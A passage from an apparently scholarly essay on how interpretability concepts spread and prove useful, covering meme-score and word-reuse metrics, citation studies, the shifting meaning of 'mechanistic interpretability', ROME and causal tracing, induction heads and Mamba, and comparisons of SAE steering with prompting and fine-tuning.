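The 16 means that a paper is 16 times as likely to use the term if it cites a paper that does. The score of 1.6 is informative mainly in comparison with the scores of other terms in the same collection. For a word like "the", which nearly every paper contains regardless of what it cites, $P_m$, $f_m$ and the meme score are all close to 1.

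The score doesn't establish that the 80 authors picked up the term from the papers they cite, because papers on the same subject cite each other and need the same words. Several of the top physics memes are chemical formulas such as MgB₂, which authors presumably use because they are studying that material. The 20 papers in the other group are also ambiguous, since their authors may have arrived at the term independently or heard it in a talk and cited nobody.

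Rare terms need a correction. Suppose that one of the 1,000 papers coins a term, and only three papers cite it, all of which use the term. The formula gives $P_m=997$ and $M_m\approx 4$, so a term that four papers use would beat the one that a hundred use. Kuhn and colleagues therefore add a small number $\delta$, usually 3:

$$P_m=\frac{d_{m\to m}}{d_{\to m}+\delta}\Big/\frac{d_{m\to\overline{m}}+\delta}{d_{\to\overline{m}}+\delta}$$

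This lowers the rare term's meme score to 0.5, but the common one's only from 1.6 to about 1.4.

They applied the score to the titles and abstracts of nearly half a million physics papers from 1893 to 2009. Two doctoral students with physics degrees, working separately, agreed that 81% of the 150 top-scoring terms were important physics concepts, compared with only 25% of a random sample of phrases. So the score is good at finding what physicists care about, although it also picks up fragments such as "black". It matches exact strings, so "black hole" and "black holes" have separate places in the top 50. A similar count would treat "sparse autoencoder" and "SAE" as different terms.

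### New words and who reuses them

Arts, Melluso and Veugelers (2025), in *Beyond Citations*, look for the first appearance of a term and then count how many later papers repeat it. Their collection contains the titles and abstracts of 75 million papers from 1901 to 2023, and they exclude words already present in earlier publications. If a paper introduces $n$ new words, and $u_i$ later papers reuse word $i$, then

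$$\text{New Word Reuse}=\sum_{i=1}^{n}(1+u_i)$$

A paper with two new words, one reused by 50 later papers and the other by one, scores $51+2=53$, the number of reuses plus the number of new words. Arts and colleagues calculate the same score for new noun phrases, and for pairs of words or phrases that nobody had used together before. A 1948 physics paper introduced "transistor", which 128,821 later papers reuse. Such wide reuse is very unusual. Only about 7% of papers introduce a new word at all, and 25% introduce a new noun phrase.

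To check that reuse reflects something important, they matched each of 584 papers connected with Nobel Prizes to another paper from the same journal, year and subfield. Phrase reuse distinguished the two groups better than any other measure they tried, including several based on citations. It still missed some of the Nobel papers, such as those behind the 2004 chemistry prize for work on how cells break down proteins.

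Papers that reuse a new phrase are about 45 times as likely to cite the paper that introduced it as similar papers that don't reuse it. Yet only 0.94% of them cite it, according to the 2023 version of *Beyond Citations*, and the share for new words is 0.85%. Meng and colleagues found far more citations per mention, probably because they started from well-known discoveries with an identifiable founding paper. Arts and colleagues count every new phrase, including ordinary ones such as "x-ray diffraction", which dates from 1914.

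Anyone tracking interpretability's vocabulary this way would have trouble identifying where terms originated. Meng and colleagues found that for 78.8% of 880 founding papers, the catchphrase appears in neither the title nor the abstract. They infer that other researchers usually supply it. In those cases, a search of only titles and abstracts would trace the term to a later paper. A bigger difficulty is that interpretability researchers often give old words new meanings. "Induction head" should be fairly easy to follow, but "superposition", "feature", "circuit" and "probe" were in use long before they were applied to neural networks. A person or a language model has to read the sentences containing those words to tell which meaning is intended.

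### Interpretability's uptake among language researchers

*From Insights to Actions* (Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues, 2024) is the main study of the uptake of interpretability research. It tests the complaint that this research rarely gives practical guidance and so has little effect on how people build models. The study covers natural language processing (NLP) from 2018 to 2024 and combines citation counts, purposes of citation, close reading and a survey. Its category "interpretability and analysis" covers any paper that aims at a deeper understanding of how NLP systems behave or work inside, so it includes many papers that test a model's behaviour without looking inside it.

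Mosbach and colleagues built a citation graph of 185,384 papers, starting with all papers from 2018 to 2023 at ACL and EMNLP, two leading NLP conferences, and adding every paper that those cite or that cites them. The conferences sort papers into subject tracks, which they used to identify 477 interpretability papers in the initial set. For papers from elsewhere, they trained a classifier to predict the track from the title and abstract. It was 78.1% and 87.8% accurate on two sets of papers with known labels, so the findings about who cites whom are approximate.

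A few highly cited papers can dominate a field's citation total, so the researchers used the Citation Success Index, the probability that a random paper from one group has more citations than a random paper from another group published in the same year. For 2023, an interpretability paper had a 57.1% chance of having more citations than a machine translation paper. Only the ethics and large language model tracks did better than interpretability that year. This is a respectable result, though 57.1% is close to the 50% that would mean neither group had an advantage.

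Most citations to interpretability papers come from outside the subfield, so interpretability researchers aren't only citing each other. This doesn't show unusual reach, however, because interpretability does not stand out from the other tracks on this measure. Betweenness centrality, which measures how often a paper lies on the shortest chain of citations between two others, is a better sign of reach. The median interpretability paper scored $1.23\times10^{-7}$, second only to papers on large language models, at $1.95\times10^{-7}$.

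Authors cite influential interpretability papers most often as background, then for their methods, and least often to compare results. By contrast, they cite the most popular papers from outside the subfield mainly for methods, as one would expect, since many of those papers introduced datasets and models.

Two of the researchers then read the titles and abstracts of 585 papers and noted their themes. Survey respondents had named 29 of these more than once as an influence on their work. The other 556 came from the citation graph: the 50 most cited interpretability papers, the 50 most cited papers from outside interpretability, and 456 outside papers that Semantic Scholar marks as highly influenced by one of the ten most cited interpretability papers. More than a third of those 456 papers propose new methods.

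Mosbach and colleagues present this as a counterexample to the claim that interpretability never leads to better models. It is a good counterexample, and would be better if it traced how a single finding led to a single method. It is weaker as a measure of influence without a comparison to the share of all NLP papers that propose a method, which could be just as high. Some of the methods also reduce social bias in models, and the papers proposing them cite datasets for detecting stereotypes. Those citations reflect the influence of a benchmark rather than of a description of a network's internals.

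Mosbach and colleagues also asked whether the most successful work outside the subfield depends on interpretability. Of the 50 most cited outside papers, 22 show strong influence from at least one interpretability paper and 28 show none. They conclude that this work acknowledges interpretability findings but is probably not driven by them.

In their reading, the researchers also found that many influential interpretability papers introduced a new metaphor for what a model does, such as the residual stream or Geva and colleagues' key-value memories. They did not count how many people use either term. But the survey, which ran from March to June 2024, asked how often people use concepts from interpretability in their daily work. Of the 138 respondents, 61% did not work on interpretability.

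| Survey answer | Work on interpretability | Work on other topics |
|---|---|---|
| Use its concepts day to day (median answer) | Often | Sometimes |
| It gives them research ideas | 91% | 60% |
| It changes how they think of models' abilities and limits | 77% | 65% |
| It helps them explain their own results | 64% | 59% |

For a descriptive field, these may be the most informative numbers in the study, because a paper can change how somebody thinks about a model without that person ever citing it. Only nine respondents said interpretability had no effect on their work, and 133 considered it important. Their ratings varied by area. For example, 72% called it very important for research on bias, but 31% said it was not important for engineering large language models, where its critics most want to see results.

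Most respondents agreed that progress in NLP over the previous five years would have been slower without interpretability, but not impossible. Respondents who worked on interpretability, read a lot of it or often used its concepts rated its effect on progress lower than the others did. Mosbach and colleagues suggest that these insiders may know the field better. Another possibility is that outsiders come across only the famous papers, while insiders also read the average ones. If so, both groups could be right, and a funder who wants to know about the typical paper should ask the insiders.

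The respondents were not a random sample. People who care about interpretability were probably more likely to answer, doctoral students made up 41.3% of the total, and only one respondent was an industry practitioner who did no research. The citation graph started from two conferences, so it may miss influential work from the big machine learning conferences, LessWrong and Anthropic's website, where much of the work on features and circuits appeared. Some respondents, including one who wrote "It's cool! That's enough for me," objected to measuring interpretability by its effect on NLP at all.

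More recent figures are cruder and count only how many papers use the field's name. According to *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a Web of Science search for "mechanistic interpretability" returned 3 publications for 2022, 9 for 2023 and 23 for 2024. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) reports 100 papers on the topic at three venues in 2025, 3.7 times as many as the year before, and suggests there could be 300 to 500 a year by 2027. The two counts cover different collections, so they don't form a single series, but both show rapid growth. Neither measures uptake outside the field.

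### Popular terms for things that may not exist

A widely used concept, like a fertile theory, may describe something that does not exist. In Kuhn and colleagues' ranking of physics memes, "unparticle" came second. It refers to a hypothetical kind of matter that Howard Georgi proposed in 2007 and that no experiment has detected. "Higgsless", which describes theories that explain the masses of particles without a Higgs boson, came fiftieth. Physicists at CERN announced the discovery of a Higgs boson in 2012, less than three years after the data end.

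Physicists weren't necessarily wrong to adopt "Higgsless", since the word let them state a possibility precisely enough to work out its consequences, which is a kind of fruitfulness. But papers that argue against Higgsless theories use the word as well as papers that defend them, and every measure described so far would count both as uptake. When a term implies a hypothesis, as "superposition" does, it would be better to count papers that test the hypothesis separately from papers that assume it, because a large number of the latter shows only that many people find the assumption convenient.

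### One term, four meanings

A popular term can also come to mean several things at once, as "column" did in neuroscience. The name "mechanistic interpretability" is a more recent example, with a short and well-documented history. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, distinguish four ways in which researchers use it:

1. Research that finds the causal mechanisms inside a network that lead from input to output.
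2. Any research that describes a model's internals.
3. Any research by members of a particular community, which grew up around concerns about AI safety.
4. All interpretability research, especially on language models.

Chris Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability", which first appeared publicly in the series of articles that began with *Zoom In* in 2020. He wanted to distinguish the study of circuits from saliency maps, which dominated interpretability for image models at the time and were attracting criticism. The distinction made sense for image models. But when Olah and others turned to language models in 2021, they entered a field where people had been studying neurons, attention and internal representations for years, and had held a popular workshop on the subject since 2018. The newcomers' methods no longer set them apart, so the term came to indicate who had done the work.

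This produced some strange classifications. In a 2022 guide to the field, Neel Nanda counted activation patching (copying activations from one run of a model into another) as mechanistic. He credited the technique to a paper on editing facts in language models, but classed that paper as not mechanistic. Gradient-based attribution methods, which include many saliency maps, later returned as mechanistic tools.

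Many of the older community's members eventually adopted the label "mechanistic interpretability" too. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, they did so because students wanted to work on it, funders had money for it, and using the term signalled that a researcher was taking part in the conversation. These reasons have little to do with how useful the concept is. Saphra and Wiegreffe also credit the newcomers with making the whole field popular. A count would show a steep rise in adoption, even though the concept was becoming vaguer.

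Others have tried to make the term stricter. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) uses a definition by Ayonrinde and Jaburi, on which a mechanistic explanation must concern the network itself, refer to real entities inside it, trace a continuous causal chain and yield testable predictions. A catalogue of features that predicts nothing would fail this definition, yet it clearly belongs to mechanistic interpretability in the second of Saphra and Wiegreffe's senses. In *Understanding AI from the Inside* (November 2026), Barez, Wu and colleagues wrote that the field's scope and standards were still evolving, and that previously scattered groups of researchers had come together under the term. A vague term can evidently unite researchers, and a precise one might have done so less well.

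It took neuroscientists decades to notice that the meaning of "column" had changed. A reviewer could detect such a change sooner by drawing a random sample of papers that use a term and having two people independently record its meaning in each paper. This is feasible, since Mosbach and colleagues' two readers agreed more than 90% of the time on the themes of the papers they annotated. If most of the sampled papers use the term more loosely than its inventor did, the original concept has not spread, however often the word appears.

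### Whose concepts get taken up

Comparing two concepts by their uptake is fair only if equally good concepts are equally likely to be taken up. Hofstra, Kulkarni and colleagues (2020), in *The Diversity–Innovation Paradox in Science*, found evidence that they aren't. They analysed about 1.2 million American doctoral theses from 1977 to 2015 and looked for pairs of concepts that no earlier thesis had connected. For example, Lilian Bruch was the first to link "HIV" with "monkeys". The researchers measured how often later theses used each new link. About half of the links never caught on.

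Women and nonwhite students introduced more new links than men and white students, but later authors took up each of their links less often. The comparison held institution, discipline and year of graduation constant. Hofstra and colleagues partly explain the gap between women and men by showing that women's links tended to join concepts further apart in meaning, and such links get far less uptake whoever proposes them. Nobody judged the quality of the links, so the study cannot show that they were equally good. Arts and colleagues also criticise the method because the software that identifies concepts learns from the whole collection and may favour ideas that later succeeded.

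In *The Innovation Recognition Paradox*, Biliotti, Riccaboni and colleagues (2026) examined 261,452 papers by single authors in the United States and separated two kinds of novelty. Men were slightly more likely to combine concepts in surprising ways, which contradicts Hofstra and colleagues. Women were more likely to combine sources from different disciplines in surprising ways, and these combinations more often became common later. But women's papers appeared in less prestigious journals than equally innovative papers by men and tended to receive less credit through citations, so ideas can apparently spread without their authors getting the credit. Both studies infer gender from names.

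The size of such gaps may depend on the measure. *Big Missing Data* (2017) split the propagation score of 15 physics memes by the gender of the cited authors and found a notable difference for only one, "spin".

None of these studies looked at interpretability, but Saphra and Wiegreffe describe a case from that field that doesn't involve gender. Two groups applied activation patching to neural networks in 2020, but Nanda's guide credited the technique to a paper published two years later. Researchers who learned the field from guides like this one would naturally cite the later paper. Anyone judging the three papers by citations would then conclude that the earlier two had contributed less to the technique, when they had reached a different audience.

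## When a finding leads to new methods

Mosbach and colleagues counted new methods in papers that draw on interpretability, but didn't trace how an earlier finding contributed to any one method. Two well-known cases are documented well enough that we can try to trace this.

### Citing a finding, getting an idea from it, and depending on it

A paper that introduces a method may simply cite a finding. The finding may also have given the method's designers an idea, or the method may work only because the finding is true. These three connections call for different evidence, though people often talk as if they were the same.

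A reference list is enough to show that a finding was cited, but showing that it inspired a method requires looking at what the designers say they had in mind, which other sources they name, and whether some design choice would be hard to explain without the finding. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because researchers write their introductions after the work is done and tend to simplify how they got there.

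Only an experiment can show that a new method depends on the finding that led to it. Suppose a method removes a model's ability to write French by deleting neurons that an earlier paper labelled "French neurons". If deleting the same number of random neurons works equally well, the method doesn't depend on the labels, even if its designers would never have thought of it without them.

It also matters whether the method would have appeared without the finding. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, by Orgad, Barez and colleagues, limits its definition of an action to decisions that people would not otherwise have taken. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the finding, but it was probably dispensable if the same idea was available from other sources, if similar methods already existed, or if something unrelated, such as the cost of computation, had been holding the method back.

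Orgad and colleagues give two examples of descriptive work that led to something practical. They say the account of feed-forward layers as memories "directionally motivated" later work on editing models, and they describe the discovery of induction heads as "directly influencing" the design of Mamba, an alternative to the transformer. Readers can check both claims against the later papers.

### Feed-forward layers as memories

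A transformer's feed-forward layers, unlike its attention heads, process each token's vector separately. They contain about two-thirds of the model's parameters. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, proposed a way to read them. Leaving out some constants, a feed-forward layer turns a vector $x$ into

$$\text{FF}(x)=\sum_i f(x\cdot k_i)\,v_i$$

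The layer compares the input with each "key" $k_i$. The better the match, the more of the corresponding "value" $v_i$ the layer adds to its output. The function $f$ sets negative matches to zero.

This follows from algebra alone, so it would also be true of an untrained network. Geva and colleagues wanted to know what a trained model stores in these memories. They took a 16-layer language model, picked ten keys at random from each layer, and collected the 25 pieces of text that best matched each key. Graduate students then looked for patterns in the text and found at least one for each of the 160 keys, with an average of 3.6 per key. For example, one key in layer 13 responded to text that ends partway through a time range, such as "between 3 pm and 7".

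The values were harder to interpret. The researchers converted each value into a ranking of possible next words, then checked whether the top word was the one that followed the text that best matched the value's key. This almost never happened in the first ten layers. The rate rose to 3.5% in the upper layers, far above the 0.0004% expected by chance, but the top word was still usually wrong.

### ROME

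Researchers were already trying to change single facts in a language model without retraining it. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Kevin Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) first looked for where the model stores a fact. Their technique, causal tracing, runs the model three times. In the first run, the model is given "The Space Needle is in downtown" and normally answers "Seattle". In the second, the researchers add random noise to the words "Space Needle", which usually spoils the answer. In the third, they keep the noise but restore one internal state to its value from the first run. If "Seattle" becomes likely again, that state must carry some of the information.

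Meng, Bau and colleagues did this for 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single state in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. At that token, feed-forward layers accounted for up to 6.6 points and attention for only 1.6. They concluded that feed-forward layers in the middle of the model recall facts about a subject as the model finishes reading its name.

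To test this, they built an editor called Rank-One Model Editing (ROME). It treats the second weight matrix $W$ of one feed-forward layer as a memory that turns keys into values. To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME first computes the key $k_*$ that the layer produces for "Space Needle". It then searches for a value $v_*$ that makes the model answer "Paris". Finally, it replaces $W$ with

$$\hat W=W+\frac{(v_*-Wk_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{T}}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{T}k_*}$$

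Multiplying both sides by $k_*$ gives $\hat Wk_*=v_*$, so the new fact is stored. The matrix $C$ records which keys usually occur together in ordinary text, and including it minimizes the disturbance to other memories. On a standard test, the edited model gave the new answer 99.8% of the time. Ordinary fine-tuning reached 99.6%, so ROME's main advantage was on harder tests, where its edits could carry over to rephrased questions without changing the answers to unrelated ones.

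### What ROME owes to the description

Meng, Bau and colleagues cite Geva and colleagues for the observation that feed-forward layers can act as memories, and say their own results fit it. But they point out that the earlier account gives every neuron its own key and value, whereas ROME treats the whole matrix as one memory. They took that idea from two 1972 papers, one by Teuvo Kohonen and one by James Anderson. The method of inserting a new key-value pair came from a 2020 paper by Bau and others on networks that generate images.

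The idea of feed-forward layers as memories had other sources too. Geva and colleagues credit a 2019 paper with a similar observation, and *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* (2022) traces the possibility back to the researchers who introduced the transformer in 2017. ROME's designers also compared it with several earlier editors. Something like ROME would therefore probably have appeared without the study of the 160 keys. But the study did give evidence that the memories in a trained model have recognisable content, which was a good reason to look for facts there, so "directionally motivated" seems a fair description of its influence on ROME.

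It is harder to argue that ROME depends on what the graduate students found. Any matrix that turns vectors into other vectors can serve as a memory in Kohonen's sense, whether or not people can recognise patterns in its keys. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) applied ROME to Mamba, which doesn't have a transformer's feed-forward layers. For ROME to work, changing one matrix at the right token must affect the answer without disrupting much else, and its designers tested that directly.

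### Hase and colleagues on locating and editing

Causal tracing has a stronger claim to credit, since it guided which layer to edit. Meng, Bau and colleagues also hoped that successful edits would confirm their account of where the model stores facts. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, noticed that this argument relied on averages. On average, tracing pointed to the middle layers, and edits there worked. But if tracing finds where a fact is stored, editing a given layer should work better for facts that tracing places in that layer than for others.

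They tested this on GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, using 652 facts that it knew. For each fact, they measured how much of the right answer's lost probability came back when they restored a given layer. They then used ROME to write a false answer into that layer and calculated a rewrite score,

$$\frac{p_{\text{after}}-p_{\text{before}}}{1-p_{\text{before}}}$$

where $p$ is the probability of the false answer. An edit that raises $p$ from 0.2 to 0.8 makes three-quarters of the possible improvement and scores 0.75. They repeated this at nine layers, including layer 6, ROME's default for this model.

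At layer 6 the correlation between tracing and editing success was −0.13, so edits went very slightly worse for facts that tracing placed there. At most other layers it was close to zero. Hase and colleagues also found that the choice of edited layer explained 94.7% of the variation in rewrite scores. The tracing result alone explained 1.6%, and adding it to the choice of layer raised the total to 94.8%.

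ROME's average rewrite score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every layer tested except the last, which leaves little variation within a layer for tracing to explain. That could make the comparison unfair, but the result also held for stricter measures of success, such as whether the edit carried over to paraphrases, and for a second model, a second dataset and other editing methods.

Hase and colleagues then tested whether the connection held for other tasks. Knowing where a fact is stored might help with erasing or strengthening it, even if it doesn't help with replacing it. They also designed a task with the same noisy input that tracing uses. Across all these tasks and four editing methods, tracing never explained more than an extra 3.2% of the variation.

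They suggest that an edit to one layer can override whatever other layers contribute, so a fact stored in some layers could have been stored in many others. Meng, Bau and colleagues had already conjectured that any middle layer could store any fact equally well. If so, tracing a particular fact was unlikely to show which of those layers to edit.

Causal tracing was still of some use because it drew attention to the last token of the subject's name, where ROME does work better than at other tokens. Hase and colleagues conclude that tracing shows where a model carries information as it answers, which is a different question from where to intervene. They studied only short English statements and models of up to 6 billion parameters, so later work on larger models and other designs matters.

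### What later work has added

Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026), in *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, tried every layer for every fact in three models. They found that a single fixed layer usually does almost as well as the best layer for each fact. The fixed layer did worst on a set of biographical facts, where it scored 0.83 in GPT-2 XL, compared with 0.89 for the best layer for each fact and 0.69 for the layer chosen by causal tracing. In Gemma 3, the largest model at 12 billion parameters, the fixed layer scored 0.85 and the layer chosen by tracing scored 0.68. This agrees with the earlier result that the layer matters a great deal and that tracing is a poor way to choose it.

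Tracing has been a better guide to the general region to edit than to the exact layers. In *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Park and Jo (2026) studied models that fill in blanks throughout a text instead of writing from left to right. Tracing identified the same region as in ordinary models, the early and middle feed-forward layers at the subject's last token, and edits there worked. But the best layers for editing only partly overlapped with the ones tracing identified, so Park and Jo chose layers by trying them.

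Other papers still rely on causal tracing. *Moir* (2026) uses it to choose a range of layers in each of six models. *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) compares it with editing the last three layers of Gemma 3. Tracing raised the success rate of edits from 94.8% to 95.2%. It helped more on a finer test of whether edits generalise, raising the score from 70.9 to 75.0, but made the model slightly worse at leaving similar facts unchanged. A count of papers that use causal tracing would include both, but only the second gives any idea of what tracing contributed.

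A defender of localisation could reply that causal tracing is too coarse. *Precise Localization of Memories* (2025), which looks for individual neurons, reports better edits than earlier tracing-based methods, which often changed similar but unrelated facts. *SCAN* (2026), which looks for small circuits, reports beating other editors on almost every measure after 1,000 edits in a row. These results are encouraging, but the new editors differ from the others in several ways, so a better score doesn't by itself show that the facts were where the method located them.

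Testing whether a localisation method finds where a model stores information requires knowing the right answer in advance. *LACUNA* (2026) points out that checking one method against another shows only whether they agree. It therefore forces a model to store new information in chosen parameters during training, and then tests whether methods for removing knowledge can find it. This is a good design, though a model may store information differently when training doesn't dictate the location.

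Researchers still describe feed-forward layers as memories, independently of ROME. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compares feed-forward layers with SAEs, a method that grew out of the superposition hypothesis, as a way to find readable features.

### From induction heads to Mamba

An induction head lets a model that has seen "Harry Potter" once in its prompt complete the next "Harry" with "Potter". In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) argued that these heads play a major role in in-context learning, a model's ability to use what is in its prompt, even in large models and for tasks other than literal copying.

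People who design new kinds of language model took an interest. A transformer compares every token with all the earlier ones, so the cost grows with the square of the text's length. A state-space model instead carries a summary $h_t$ of fixed size, which it updates at each token $x_t$:

$$h_t=Ah_{t-1}+Bx_t\qquad y_t=Ch_t$$

This takes much less computation for long texts, but until 2022 such models were noticeably worse at language. In *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022) used two small artificial tasks to find out why. In one, named after induction heads, the model has to recall what followed a special token earlier in the text. In the other, associative recall, it has to remember several pairs and, when given one item, produce its partner. They chose these tasks because Olsson and colleagues had argued that abilities of this kind account for most in-context learning.

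Two state-space models, S4D and Gated State Spaces, did badly. Fu and colleagues inferred that such models had trouble remembering a token after a particular event and comparing tokens with each other, so they designed a layer called H3 to do both. The table gives the accuracy of small two-layer models on the two tasks and the perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token) of larger models on ordinary web text.

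| Model | Induction head task | Associative recall | Perplexity (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| S4D | 35.6% | 86.0% | 24.9 |
| Gated State Spaces | 6.8% | 78.0% | 24.0 |
| H3 | 100% | 99.8% | 21.0 |
| Transformer | 100% | 100% | 20.6 |

H3 nearly closed the gap with the transformer. The paper explains where the design came from and also credits linear attention, an earlier form of attention that needs less computation, as a loose inspiration. However, the tasks are only a rough guide to a model's quality. S4D did better than Gated State Spaces on both tasks but was worse at predicting real text.

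A year later, Gu and Dao (2023) wrote in *Mamba* that they were building on intuition from two artificial tasks, induction heads and selective copying, in which a model must remember some tokens and ignore the filler between them. Earlier state-space models fail at this because $A$, $B$ and $C$ are the same for every token, so the model can't select which tokens to remember. Mamba uses the current token to recalculate $B$, $C$ and a setting that controls how quickly the summary fades. In one comparison, this change alone raised accuracy on selective copying from 18.3% to 97.0%.

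Gu and Dao trained a small Mamba model on the induction task with sequences of 256 tokens, and it still had perfect accuracy on sequences of more than a million. No other model they tested worked beyond twice its training length. On real language, a Mamba model with 2.8 billion parameters averaged 63.3% on a set of standard tests, compared with 61.7% for Pythia, a transformer with 6.9 billion.

So induction heads influenced Mamba, but "directly influencing" describes H3 better. By the time of Mamba, researchers in this area were already using induction heads as a test, one of the two tests that Gu and Dao name.

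Mamba might well have appeared without it. Gu and Dao call the selection mechanism quite natural and mention earlier attempts at special cases. They also prove that, in its simplest form, Mamba's update reduces to

$$h_t=(1-g_t)h_{t-1}+g_tx_t$$

where the current token determines $g_t$, a number between 0 and 1. This is the gate of a recurrent neural network, a much older design. What had held selection back was speed, since the fast way to train state-space models required the same $A$, $B$ and $C$ throughout. Much of the paper describes an algorithm that gets round this by making better use of a graphics processor's memory, and that part owes nothing to induction heads.

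The task is still in use. *Geometric SSM* (2025) tests a new state-space model on it and on a harder version in which the cue is a sequence of tokens instead of a single token.

### Which heads matter for in-context learning

Meanwhile, other researchers had found a different possible cause of in-context learning, function vectors. A function vector is a compact representation of a task, such as giving a word's opposite. A few attention heads compute it from the examples in a prompt, and adding it to a model's activations can make the model perform the task without any examples. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) found that only some of these heads behave like induction heads.

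In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared induction heads with function vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They gave each model ten examples of a task and a new case to solve, then disabled heads by replacing their output with its average. Disabling induction heads reduced accuracy, as earlier studies had found. But induction heads also tend to score fairly highly as function vector heads, so Yin and Steinhardt repeated the experiment while sparing the top 2% of function vector heads. In models with more than a billion parameters, disabling induction heads then reduced accuracy about as little as disabling random heads. Disabling function vector heads while sparing the top induction heads still caused a large drop in accuracy.

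They trace much of the disagreement to two meanings of "in-context learning". Olsson and colleagues had measured how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th, while most researchers use the term for the ability to learn a task from a few examples. In models with more than 345 million parameters, disabling induction heads affected Olsson and colleagues' measure more than disabling function vector heads did, though the difference shrank as models grew. The broad claim was therefore partly right about what they measured, but mostly wrong about learning from a few examples, which others took them to be explaining.

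Induction heads may still matter during training. In the Pythia models, they appeared after about 1,000 of 143,000 training steps, and function vector heads after about 16,000. Several function vector heads began as induction heads, but no function vector head became an induction head. Yin and Steinhardt speculate that models learn the simpler mechanism as a step towards the more complex one. Testing this would require preventing induction heads from forming and seeing whether function vector heads still appear.

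None of this affects how well Mamba works. Earlier state-space models were bad at recalling tokens, whatever causes in-context learning in transformers, and the artificial task showed this with little compute.

### What credit a partly wrong idea deserves

On a generous view, an idea deserves credit for whatever people build with its help, even if the idea is false. Designers need a starting point, and a wrong idea that leads to the right experiment helps them more than a correct one that suggests nothing. Induction heads gave engineers a useful test, and causal tracing led ROME's designers to a good token and a workable set of layers. By this standard, exploratory work can succeed even if its main claim turns out to be false.

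On a stricter view, a finding deserves credit only for what the method needs from it. ROME needs a suitable token and layer to edit, but not an account of where each fact is stored. Similarly, designing Mamba required a task that exposes poor recall, which doesn't depend on a theory of in-context learning. Giving the findings more credit than this rewards luck and encourages people to treat a working method as proof of the idea that led to it.

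The generous view is fair for judging whether past work was worth doing, provided that the credit is shared with the method's other sources and discounted if the method would have been developed anyway. By that standard, induction heads deserve a good deal of credit for H3 and less for Mamba, and the study of the 160 keys deserves a modest share for ROME. The stricter view is the right one for anyone who plans to rely on a finding for a new purpose.

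When the purpose is to remove dangerous knowledge from a model, it matters a great deal whether the account of where a fact is stored is true. Correcting an outdated fact only requires that the model give the new answer. But if an edit merely overrides a fact that is also stored elsewhere, someone may still be able to extract the original. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) raises this worry about methods that choose where to edit by tracing a model's output, and proposes targeting the layers where the fact is looked up instead. ROME's success at changing answers is little evidence that the account of where the fact is stored is true.

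## Usefulness in audits and safety work

People who check AI models for dangerous behaviour have little use for a description of a network's internals unless it helps them find or fix something. Providing that help is harder than producing a fruitful concept, a popular term or a new method, because someone outside interpretability research has to act on the finding and do better as a result.

### Actionability

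Orgad and colleagues set out this standard in May 2026. They call interpretability work actionable if it produces insights about a model that guide actions towards some other goal, such as making the model safer or helping a doctor decide when to trust it. Work can be more or less actionable on two dimensions, concreteness and validation. Concreteness is how precisely a paper specifies the action, and ranges from a remark that the results "could inform safety research" to an exact procedure with implementation details. Validation is the evidence that the action works, and ranges from none to systematic tests showing a benefit outside interpretability.

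They rate Geva and colleagues' account of feed-forward layers as memories low on both dimensions, and ROME, a model-editing method that drew on it, high on both. They also rate highly a study that found new chess concepts in AlphaZero, a program that plays better than any human, and showed that human players could learn them.

In the first pair of ratings, the low-rated study helped to motivate the high-rated one, so a new paper's score may understate how useful it will become. Orgad and colleagues accept this. They call exploratory work imperative for the field, and they don't dispute David Bau's argument for curiosity-driven research that nobody yet knows which techniques will prove useful. They want researchers to keep track of what their findings make possible, but they don't require every paper to have an immediate use. So a low score is no reason to reject a descriptive paper, though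 a funder might reasonably worry about a line of work that gets low scores for years.

The most useful demand from Orgad and colleagues is that researchers compare interpretability methods with other ways of solving the same problem. Researchers often test a new method only against other interpretability methods, which Orgad and colleagues call "grading on a curve". But someone who wants a model to refuse harmful requests more often can also tell it to in the prompt, or fine-tune it. One way to fine-tune with little compute is LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. If steering with SAE features works no better than prompting or fine-tuning, that person has no reason to use it, even if it beats every other kind of steering.

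Another argument for judging findings by their usefulness is that applying a finding tests whether it is real, because an artifact of the analysis would probably not help anyone. The model-editing method ROME complicates this argument, since its edits worked without confirming the account of where facts are stored. An application tests a finding only if the application would have failed had the finding been false.

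Few researchers have much incentive to run such tests. Conferences accept papers for a novel method alone, and reviewers may dismiss an application as mere engineering. Even at a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, 21.8% of submissions had at least one reviewer who complained that the work was not actionable enough.

### Sparse autoencoders against simple tools

SAEs have undergone more of these tests than any other product of exploratory interpretability. Templeton and colleagues showed that changing an SAE feature's activation could change what a model wrote, which raised hopes that SAEs would give people fine control over models. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) later compared this kind of steering with prompting, fine-tuning and several simpler ways of using activations.

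They took 500 concepts from the published labels of SAE features for Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google, and ran two tests on the versions with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters. In the detection test, each method scored texts for the presence of a concept. The measure was the probability that a text with the concept gets a higher score than one without it, so guessing would give 0.5. In the steering test, the model followed ordinary instructions while each method tried to bring the concept into its answers. A language model then gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 points for including the concept ($c$), following the instruction ($r$) and fluency ($f$), and the researchers combined the points as

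$$\frac{3}{\frac{1}{c}+\frac{1}{r}+\frac{1}{f}}$$

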